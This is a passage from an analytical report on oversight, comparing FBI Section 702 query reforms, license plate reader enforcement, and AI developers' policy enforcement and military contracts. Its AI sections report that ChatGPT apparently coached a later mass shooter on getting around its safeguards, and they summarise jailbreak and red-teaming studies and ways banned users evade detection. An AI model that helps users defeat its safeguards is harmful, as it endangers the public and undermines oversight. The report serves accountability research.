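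The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) gives the main account of what followed. From about 2016, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which is separate from the FBI, found a growing number of improper searches. Many came from batch jobs, in which one user searched for many people at once under a single justification. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the FBI's search rules every year, found that the FBI's practices were inconsistent with both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It also faulted the FBI for not requiring staff to document their reasons.

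The first fix didn't work well. In 2019 the FBI began to require a reason for each search aimed at an American, but users could pick one from a menu. Serious violations continued, including one batch search of people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 and others covering more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2021 the court questioned whether a menu choice amounted to a written statement of facts. Reviewers also caught staff using workarounds to read results without entering any reason.

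### What the FBI changed, and what the numbers did

The FBI's databases had included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so some staff searched it without knowing. In the summer of 2021 the FBI reversed this default and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs. That fall it replaced the menu of preset reasons for a search with a text box. In April 2024 Congress added stronger controls. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve almost every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department had to audit every search for an American.

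| Year to November | Recorded searches for Americans | Reviewed searches that failed the legal test | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | not given | Internal audit office announced |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% | Data excluded by default, lawyers approve large batches, reasons in the user's own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% | Annual online training, advance approval for searches on politicians and journalists |
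| 2023 | 57,094 | not given | Escalating penalties, lawyers approve all batches, reason required before the search |
| 2024 | 5,518 | under 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) | Approval and audit of every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | not given | |

The 2025 count comes from an FBI letter to two senators, described in Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

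In the year after the 2024 law took effect, the division's lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches for Americans and found that 127 had broken a rule. Of these, 68 failed the legal test itself, though these failures were much smaller than searching for thousands of campaign donors. Users had mistyped the search term in 37 of the 68, failed to narrow the search as required in 13, and lacked enough facts to justify it in 18.

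The error rates in the table aren't perfectly comparable, because the lawyers reviewed only some of the searches before 2024 and all those labeled as concerning Americans afterward. But the FBI's audit office found a similar improvement, judging 82 percent of a sample from 2020–21 compliant and 96 percent of a sample from after the default changed.

The inspector general didn't try to measure the effect of each reform, because so many overlapped. The evidence is clearest for two of them. In 2022 the surveillance court called the new default the "only apparent explanation" for a steep drop in searches. Batch jobs had produced tens of thousands of improper searches from 2019 through 2021, but reviewers found only two that failed the legal test after the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for every batch.

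Punishment was rare. The FBI adjudicated more than 800 matters between June 2023 and November 2024 and found negligence in six. It referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, describes immediate suspension of access for anyone involved in a violation, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that suspensions were not automatic and that officials sometimes waived them, for example after a typing error.

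### Why fewer recorded searches don't prove better compliance

The most quoted figure, the fall from almost three million searches to a few thousand, is weak evidence of better compliance. An agency can search less and still break the rules at the same rate. The 2021 total was also unusually high, mainly because of batch jobs in a single investigation of foreign hackers.

The FBI also changed how it counts searches. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for a warrant requirement, the published number used to reflect all searches and now approximates the number of Americans searched for. The table's figures for 2022 and 2023 still show a drop of more than half, so the new method doesn't account for the whole decline. But older published totals, such as 3.4 million for 2021, aren't comparable with the newer ones.

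The bigger problem is searches that are never counted. In August 2024 the National Security Division learned of a filter that let agents choose from a list of people in contact with a foreign target and read their communications. The FBI had not treated using the filter as a search, so agents probably used it without getting a lawyer's approval or recording a reason, and nobody audited what they did. The division told the court that it lacked the historical data to determine whether those searches had been proper.

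The FBI disabled the filter in early 2025, so the review that found 127 violations among 9,089 searches left out months when the filter was in use. The FBI now records use of the tool, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's (2026) summary of a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. Some of the increase in 2025 could come from better recording, if agents who had relied on the filter switched to searches that were counted.

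Mislabeled searches can also escape the audit. The Justice Department reviews every search that a user labels as concerning an American, but only a sample of the rest. Among 10,667 searches labeled as concerning foreigners, reviewers found 64 that concerned Americans. One employee had chosen the wrong label to see the results without writing a justification.

Some of the searches that FBI staff stopped running may have been proper. Staff told the inspector general that colleagues worried about "FISA jail," their name for the penalties, and that the paperwork discouraged people from searching. None of those interviewed said they were personally reluctant. The oversight board reported 98.5 percent compliance but raised the same concern. If agents avoid justified searches, the count falls, but the FBI may miss a threat.

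The American Prospect (2026) objects that the evidence of improvement comes from the FBI, the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office. The inspector general, for instance, relied on the division's judgments and didn't assess individual searches. The division has no direct access to the search systems, so it works from logs supplied by the FBI. But its lawyers have a long record of reporting violations to the court, which makes their findings more credible than an agency's report on itself.

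The national security unit of the FBI's internal audit office had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen vacancies. In 2025 the FBI eliminated the job of the assistant director who ran the office and moved to place the office inside another division. The 2024 law's requirement to audit every search was due to expire by April 20, 2026, and the inspector general urged the Justice Department to keep reviewing all searches.

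### Ending the contract

Cities can end a license plate reader program much faster than the FBI reformed its searches. The California cities of Redwood City, El Cerrito and Campbell ended contracts with Flock in the summer of 2026, according to a CalMatters story republished by Lookout. Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against the cameras, counted more than 200 cities or police agencies nationwide that ended plate reader contracts that August, the most in any month since 2021. Others can verify these cancellations because they are public acts.

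Once the cameras are off, they produce no new sightings that anyone could misuse. But canceling one contract doesn't necessarily end license plate reading in a city. Los Angeles police still had two other vendors after they let their agreement with Flock expire. A city should also keep the search logs and confirm that the old vendor has closed its accounts and deleted its data.

### The lawsuit against El Cajon

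California's attorney general has rarely sued over violations of the state's license plate reader law. Since June 2024 the office has contacted 18 agencies about possible or known violations, according to Lookout, and it has sued El Cajon, a city near San Diego. Some disputes end without a lawsuit. In 2022 Escondido's city attorney defended sharing plate reader data out of state, but the city later changed its practice, inewsource (2025) reports.

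El Cajon refused to change its practices, and the state sued the city in October 2025, accusing its police of sharing license plate data with agencies in more than two dozen states (CalMatters, 2025). The California Attorney General argues that the law's plain meaning prohibits such sharing. In August 2026, the San Mateo grand jury reported that El Cajon was still sharing data outside the state. The case was still in court a year after the state sued, according to Coffey.

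The lawsuit had not changed the defendant city's behavior after ten months. It may have deterred other cities, but Flock had already restricted out-of-state sharing in California before the state sued. The logs that Secure Justice collected can't separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of Flock's restriction, because the group reports only one overall share for each agency. Monthly shares from before and after each event would be a better test.

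Residents have a harder time suing over the cameras themselves. In July 2026, a California appeals court found that a company's collection of license plate data does not by itself constitute harm, according to California Courts Newsroom's *San Diego appeals court finds that license plate data collection alone* (2026).

### New laws and a proposal from the police

Several states now require audits of police plate readers or punish their misuse. Virginia's 2025 law requires police to audit their own use and report on it every year, and makes willful misuse a misdemeanor. Washington has required annual internal audits since March 2026, so the first year is not yet over. Minnesota's independent audits have run for longer. They provide good evidence about data deletion but much less about whether officers had proper reasons to search.

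California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed such a bill on license plate readers in 2025, partly because it would have made police delete data after 60 days. The bill would also have banned police from leaving the case field blank. Riverside County deputies had left that field blank for over 90 percent of the plates they added to hot lists in July and August, according to Route Fifty's *Newsom just vetoed a bill to regulate license plate readers* (2025).

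A second bill, Senate Bill 1013, would have required the attorney general's office to audit searches at random. Its sponsors had already replaced a 30-day deletion rule with a milder one, under which police would archive data after 60 days and then usually need a warrant to search it. Nearly 40 police agencies and unions opposed the bill anyway. The Assembly's majority leader stopped it on the last day of the 2026 session, before a floor vote.

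In October 2026, California's associations of police chiefs, sheriffs and rank-and-file officers published their own framework for automated license plate readers (ALPRs). *Calif. law enforcement groups propose ALPR policy framework* (Putman, 2026) reports that it calls for annual certification, audits by the Department of Justice and a criminal offense for misuse. The sheriffs' association had opposed Senate Bill 1013, saying it would make the data less useful for solving crimes. Both sides now accept some form of state audit, which suggests that the harder dispute is over how long police may keep the data and what they may use it for.

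The audits could be the most valuable part of the framework if auditors compare searches with case files. A certification is weak evidence if a chief can sign it without checking. A specific offense could make prosecutions easier, but one former Riverside deputy has already been sent to prison for six years under existing law for using Flock to stalk his former fiancée. Prosecutors can use either law only after someone discovers the misuse.

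### Fix the programs or end them?

The case for fixing these programs is that they help solve crimes and that better controls can reduce misuse. Piedmont Exedra's *‘Don’t Flock me’* reports that in a single year, license plate readers in California helped police catch suspected murderers and bank robbers and send an arsonist to prison. The FBI's record supports the claim that better controls can reduce misuse, but it also suggests that fixing a program takes years and requires an outside reviewer willing to report that the first fix failed.

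Police departments couldn't copy all of the FBI's controls, because a lawyer could not approve every search. Officers in Norfolk, Virginia, made about 115,000 plate searches a year, more than 12 times the number of FBI searches for Americans that the Justice Department reviewed in the year after the 2024 law. But a department could keep outside sharing off by default, require officers to give a reason before they see results, and require approval for searches that cover many people or involve a politician or journalist.

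Some opponents object to the data collection itself. In September 2026, two organizations asked a court to make San Diego stop using plate readers and remove its streetlight cameras, according to PANA's *ACLU asks court to compel San Diego to do away with Flock* (2026). They argue that the density of cameras violates the right to privacy in the state constitution. If they are right, perfect compliance with the city's policy would not end the privacy violation, because the cameras would still record every passing driver.

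A middle position is to keep the data but require a judge's permission to search it. Just Security argues for this in the FBI's case, with exceptions for security needs. It says a few thousand searches a year would not overwhelm the courts, and agents would have less to fear if the only penalty for a weak application were a refusal. A warrant rule still needs complete logs, because agents who didn't regard the FBI's filter as a search would not have asked a judge before using it.

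The choice also depends on how much police would lose without the cameras. Researchers could estimate this by comparing cities that ended their contracts in 2026 with similar cities that kept their cameras, looking at how many car thefts and violent crimes police solved before and after the contracts ended. This would be a better test than lists of solved cases, since officers might have solved some of those cases another way.

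## What do AI companies show about enforcing their own policies?

AI companies publish some evidence that they enforce their policies, such as the number of accounts they have banned and reports on influence campaigns they have shut down. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. But these figures leave out undetected misuse, and detection doesn't guarantee a good response. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user for activity related to gun violence but didn't tell the police. Eight months later, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

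### What developers disclosed in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 outsiders could read what developers prohibited but learned little about what happened to users who broke the rules. Klyman counted 127 restrictions, of which Anthropic had 69 in its policy and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had 6. Klyman also drew on transparency reports from 14 developers, ten of which gave some general information about enforcement. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal a decision, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for it.

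Google reported that it had taken no enforcement actions under its generative AI policy. This is as hard to interpret as the lack of misconduct records at the four California police agencies, because Google may have found no violations, not looked for them, or punished users under another policy. Klyman suspected that some firms publish a policy mainly as public relations, since it costs them nothing if they don't invest in enforcing it.

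*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

The two averages aren't fully comparable, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and scored some companies for the first time. Even so, several companies that they scored in both years lost points, including OpenAI (14), Google (6) and Anthropic (5).

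Two of the index's 100 indicators concern enforcement of acceptable-use policies, one covering the process and the other how often the company acts. Because the index measures disclosure, a good score on either would be weak evidence of good enforcement. A company could earn the point for process by clearly describing one that catches very few violations.

### How enforcement works on a hosted model

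When a developer hosts a model on its own servers, every request passes through its systems, so the developer can act before, during or after the model's response.

Developers train their models to refuse prohibited requests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, and OpenAI banned the account. A user who is refused can still try another model, and OpenAI noted in its threat report on the case that such operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

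Automated systems then look for signs of misuse that the model's training didn't prevent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, which are programs trained to sort content into categories such as threats; hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images; blocklists; and reasoning models. OpenAI has also tried to improve its detection of warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several.

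Anthropic's policy lets it block or modify a model's output when a request breaks the rules, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Users don't always know when a company has intervened. After a backlash in June 2026, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Without such a notice, users may mistake an intervention for a poor answer and can't contest it.

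At OpenAI, trained staff review activity that software has flagged. They read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for a closer investigation. Because reviewers see only flagged activity, they can correct the software's false alarms but not its misses. Reports from users can catch some of the misses. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines automated detection with user reports.

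Anthropic may respond to a violation with a warning, a suspension or a ban. OpenAI says it also tries to ban a violator's other accounts and stop the person from opening new ones. Banned users at both companies can appeal.

Both companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. OpenAI notifies the police about violence when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The threshold for a ban is lower, so the company can ban someone it considers dangerous without reporting them.

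### What the published counts mean

The table lists recent figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Google's figure from 2024.

| Measure | Company | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 42,000 |
| Child safety reports | Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 15,079 |
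| Child safety reports | OpenAI | January to June 2026 | 126,597 |
| Referrals to police | OpenAI | July to September 2026 | more than 200 |
| Actions under its generative AI policy | Google | Reported in 2024 | 0 |

Anthropic's numbers come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). OpenAI's child safety figure comes from its *Trust & transparency* page, which has no count of banned accounts. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the police referrals.

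A count of bans can't show how well a company enforces its policy unless someone also estimates how many violators it missed. If D is the number of violators the company caught and M is the number it missed, the share it caught is:

D / (D + M)

A company's published count of bans doesn't show what share of violators it caught. A company that correctly bans 1 million violators and misses another 100,000 has caught 91 percent of all violators. If it missed 9 million instead, it would publish the same count but would have caught 10 percent.

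The company could estimate M by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations that its software had not flagged. Serious misuse is probably rare, so the sample would have to be large. Outside testers could also make prohibited requests from ordinary accounts and count how many led to any action, but this would measure detection only for the kinds of misuse the testers thought of.

Changes over time are hard to interpret too. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and the January 2026 edition gives 1.45 million for the second half. The count then rose almost eightfold in six months. Misuse may have increased, but Anthropic may also have gained users, improved its detection or cracked down on people who open accounts in bulk.

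The count also mixes very different violations. Anthropic may ban people for repeatedly breaking its usage policy, breaking its terms of service, or creating an account from a country it doesn't serve. The published total has no breakdown by reason, so readers can't tell how many of the 11.4 million bans involved harmful use.

Appeals give some evidence of how many bans are mistaken. Anthropic reversed at least 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 11 percent of those appealed, compared with about 4 percent in the second half of 2024. The number of mistaken bans could be much higher, because only about one ban in 29 was appealed. Applying the 11 percent rate to every ban would give about 1.2 million mistakes, but that is probably too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

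The child safety figures show that both companies detect and report some illegal material, but the figures can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic, which may reflect differences in their users and products. OpenAI also says it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content.

Anthropic's breakdown is more informative. About 84 percent of its reports came from hash matching, which works only for images that someone has already identified. A classifier designed to find new material produced another 2,018 reports. The breakdown doesn't include an estimate of how much new material the classifier missed, so readers can't judge how well it works.

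### Evidence from threat reports

Developers also publish threat reports, which are case studies of organized misuse. These reports are better evidence of detection than a count of bans because they describe what the users did, and outsiders can check some of the details.

For example, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement made requests from which OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent, Bloomberg reported.

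OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which AI-generated social media posts led investigators to a larger operation that included a supposed think tank in Israel. Its website contained copied academic work and an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and favored Russia. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had reached relatively small audiences.

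These cases are good evidence that OpenAI can find elaborate operations and act against them. But in the Russian case, the operators' posts and website were already public when OpenAI banned their accounts. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, so readers can't infer how many similar operations it missed.

Banning an account may also fail to keep its user out. If someone buys access through a reseller, for example, the developer may see only the reseller's account, and if that account is closed, the buyer can look for another reseller. The developer's count of bans could then rise while the same people kept using its model. A developer should therefore track whether banned users come back, as well as how many accounts it closes.

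### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

On February 10, 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge killed two family members at home and then five students and an education assistant at a nearby school. Another 27 people were injured. Jung (2026), in the Korean column *AI & LAW*, recounts the attack and the lawsuits that followed.

OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning," which the company required for a referral. Global News reported that OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about the account only after the shooting.

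The ban didn't end the shooter's access either. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who opened new accounts, but it missed a second account belonging to the shooter. The company found that account only after the shooter's name became public.

OpenAI had changed its criteria for referring users "several months" before the letter. Under the new criteria, a user could pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under these criteria. The letter doesn't mention any search through older bans for cases that the new criteria would cover. Such a search might have found this account before the attack, depending on when OpenAI made the change.

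Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over a mass shooting in Canada say that its staff recommended alerting the police and that the company's global affairs team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*). OpenAI denies this, and no court has decided who is right. It is also unproven that a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

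In September 2026 a journalist revealed some of the shooter's conversations, which suggest that the model's refusals had failed as well. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes "Just be clever about it" as ChatGPT's advice.

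OpenAI promised Canada direct contacts for the police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of its automated thresholds. The Government of British Columbia (2026) complained that the company had not followed up its commitments with meaningful action for the people most affected. The province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 21. It wants compensation for public costs and a court order requiring the company to change how it handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence. Altman had apologized in April for the failure to alert the police.

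On October 30 OpenAI announced further changes. ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers even if they show no sign of violent intent, and OpenAI can end conversations that fixate on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

OpenAI made 200-odd police referrals between July and September, which shows that it now uses its power to report people. Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline for this number. To interpret it, readers would need to know how many accounts OpenAI banned for violence, how many it considered referring, and what the police found. If most referrals concerned people who posed no threat, for example, a higher number next quarter might be a bad sign.

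### What outsiders found when they tested enforcement

Outsiders can test some of a developer's safeguards without its help. For example, they can easily test the chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish customized versions of ChatGPT, because the chatbots are public. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, examined 782 of them for romance, cybersecurity or academic work. Their software wrote prompts designed to provoke violations of OpenAI's usage policies, and a language model that judged the answers found signs of violations in 58.7 percent of the chatbots.

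This is strong evidence that OpenAI's review of the store let many noncompliant chatbots through. The researchers tested only three categories and tried to provoke violations, so their results don't show the violation rate across the whole store or how often ordinary users received prohibited answers. They traced most of the problems to the underlying OpenAI models, not to the changes that users had made, so removing individual chatbots would have left much of the problem in place.

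Other researchers have tested whether users can get around a model's refusals. Klyman cites studies in which uncommon dialects and appeals to authority led models to answer prohibited requests. In another study, researchers weakened a hosted model's refusals by training it further through the developer's own service. These studies show that a developer that hosts a model may not fully control its answers. They date from 2024 or earlier, so they can't show how well current models resist the same methods.

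None of these tests covers the whole enforcement process. A refusal test checks the model's answer, but not whether the developer later noticed the attempt, warned the user or closed the account. To test those steps, researchers would need permission to make prohibited requests over several weeks, and someone with access to the company's records would have to check what its staff saw and did. The test could include users who return after a ban, since OpenAI missed a returning user in the Tumbler Ridge case.

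### Why licenses on downloadable models are hard to enforce

A developer loses nearly all these enforcement tools when it releases a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without sending requests to the developer, so the developer has no conversations to scan or accounts to close. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals by training it further.

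The remaining tool is the license, but a developer who learns of a violation may struggle to enforce the license in court. Licenses with use restrictions are usually copyright licenses, and Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright covers AI models. Some legal scholars also argue that a developer can't sue someone who obtained the model from another licensee, which would leave the developer with no remedy against many of the model's users.

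The restrictions may still influence companies with lawyers, since a large firm has reason to avoid even a small risk of a lawsuit. Klyman expects most businesses to comply. But a criminal who runs a model at home has much less to fear from a license. The license can therefore deter some misuse, even though no one can verify how many people obey it.

Cloud providers that host other companies' models can see the requests, so they are better placed to enforce policies. But they may have to enforce several different ones. In 2024 Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Amazon. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60 percent of Klyman's 127 categories. Applying the strictest rule to every model would block uses that most of the developers allow. Klyman found little evidence that providers were enforcing developers' policies.

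### What strict enforcement costs

Stricter enforcement can punish people who are trying to make AI safer. Researchers who look for weaknesses often have to make prohibited requests, which a classifier may be unable to distinguish from real attacks. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which fully exempted researchers from its policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their rules disproportionately against such work. An exemption would need some check on who qualifies, or attackers could claim to be researchers.

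Broad rules can also block useful work. Meta's Llama 2 policy prohibited uses related to operating heavy machinery if they risked injury or death, which could have covered a company using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. Rules against content about illegal drugs could hinder social services that try to keep drug users safe. A developer might decide not to enforce a rule in such cases, but a user who wants to follow the policy can't count on that.

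The most serious objection concerns privacy. Developers can't detect much misuse without examining conversations, and people tell chatbots things they might not tell anyone else. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and requires them to keep it confidential. But even a very accurate system would expose many innocent people. If software monitored 500 million users and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would read the conversations of 50,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Wrongly reporting one of these people to the police would do them far more harm than wrongly banning them.

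After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI has good reason to report more people, since it faces lawsuits for staying silent. Jung describes the opposite legal risk in South Korea, where a company that hands a user's conversations to the police may break privacy law unless someone's life or safety is in urgent danger. Jung also warns that the law could discourage detection, because a company that screens conversations may take on more responsibility for what its users do than one that doesn't.

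Jung proposes judging companies by how they decide what to do after detecting a threat. A company would set criteria in advance for contacting the police, name who decides, and record their reasons in a form that nobody could change later. In the Tumbler Ridge case, such a record could settle whether anyone at OpenAI recommended calling the police and who decided against it. An auditor could check a sample of these records without reading the conversations of users the company had never flagged.

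## Can a developer check what a government does with its model?

A developer may be unable to check how a government uses its model on classified networks, because it may see almost none of that use. Anthropic's contract prohibited certain military uses of Claude, but its chief executive could not say how the military had used the model in a war. OpenAI says its military agreement lets it verify compliance, but the public can't confirm this because the government blacked out the section on oversight.

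### Who holds the logs

For an AI model, the equivalent of a police search log is a record of each request and answer, with the account and the time. Whoever runs the computers hosting the model normally keeps this record.

| Arrangement | Who holds the log | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Full requests and answers, for as long as it keeps them |
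| The same service, under a contract to keep no data | The customer, if anyone | Each request while the model handles it, and nothing afterward |
| Another company's cloud | The cloud company or the customer | Whatever the contracts let the cloud company pass on |
| A classified network | The government and its cleared contractors | What the contract allows, usually through staff with security clearances |
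| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Nothing, unless the user shares it |

A developer that agrees to keep no customer data can still have its software block requests as they arrive. But its staff can't review past requests for patterns, and surveillance may be visible only across many requests. For example, a request to translate one phone call looks the same whether the customer has ten recordings or ten million.

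Several companies may stand between the developer and the user. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Claude spread through the Pentagon partly because Anthropic had integrated it with software from Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified work. For some of this use, therefore, Anthropic supplied Palantir, which supplied the Pentagon.

DW reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. One was Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. If the military runs one of these models from downloaded weights, the developer gets no record of its use unless the military provides one.

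### The two limits Anthropic kept

The US Department of Defense, since renamed the Department of War, first used Claude in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans."

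In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would contract only with AI companies that allowed "any lawful use" of their models, without "usage policy constraints." A letter from Senator Warren's office quotes the memo. Under such a contract, a developer would have no acceptable-use policy of its own to enforce.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with it. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

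The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) recounts that Anthropic insisted on keeping its two limits. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said the company wanted to help defend the country and had been the first to provide AI in a classified setting.

Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. The company also claimed that the government was punishing it for disagreeing. Anthropic pointed out that the department called Claude a risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. That is awkward for the department, but a customer with good reason to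 replace a product it depends on may still need time to do so.

### Two courts, two results

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
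| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation for the time being | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August: for Anthropic | September 25: for the department, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Anthropic remained excluded after the ruling because the other designation still stood. Pentagon official Emil Michael confirmed that the company was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

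The Washington court was more deferential to the government. In April it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. In September the majority held, over Judge Henderson's dissent, that the department had ample support for its conclusion and that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* dates the rehearing request to October 13.

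That request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

By then, a win might not restore much of Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September 10 (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*) and was on course to move the rest by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

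The lawsuits concern whether the government could exclude a company over its use restrictions. They don't settle whether the military followed those restrictions while using Claude.

### What Anthropic could verify

Little is public about how Anthropic could have checked compliance. The blogger thezvi compared the agreements in *A Tale of Three Contracts* and could not tell how many of the protections were in Anthropic's contract.

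Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's account suggests that the company saw very little of how the government used its model. On February 28 a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. When Bloomberg asked what role Claude had played, Amodei replied that "we don't know exactly how these models were used." *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that he nevertheless said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies.

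Amodei reasoned that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If so, the strike did not break a ban on autonomous warfare, whatever Claude contributed. But he was relying on how the military is supposed to work, not on a record of what happened.

The pace of the war makes such a record important. The Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with a platform that runs Claude, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers may have spent longer than that on each target, since they can work in parallel and may have approved many in advance. A log of who approved each target, when, and what they had looked at would show how much checking took place. Without one, "a human decided" could mean an hour's work or a click. Senior officers' approval of the West Midlands report likewise didn't mean that anyone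 had checked it.

### What OpenAI says it can verify

OpenAI finalized its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the deadline Hegseth had given Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

The agreement gives OpenAI more ways to check how the government uses its model than a written prohibition alone would. The model runs only in the cloud, not on military devices in the field. OpenAI runs the safety software, including classifiers that it can update, and places its own security-cleared engineers with the department. The company says this will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed." If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

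The contract's wording makes verification harder than the company's summary suggests. The contract allows "all lawful purposes." Its weapons clause bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A clause added on March 2 prohibits the department from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home. A classifier can recognize a request to analyze Americans' messages, but it can't determine whether someone collected them intentionally or whether the law permits it. An agency that targets foreigners can also collect many Americans' emails, as the FBI's Section 702 searches show.

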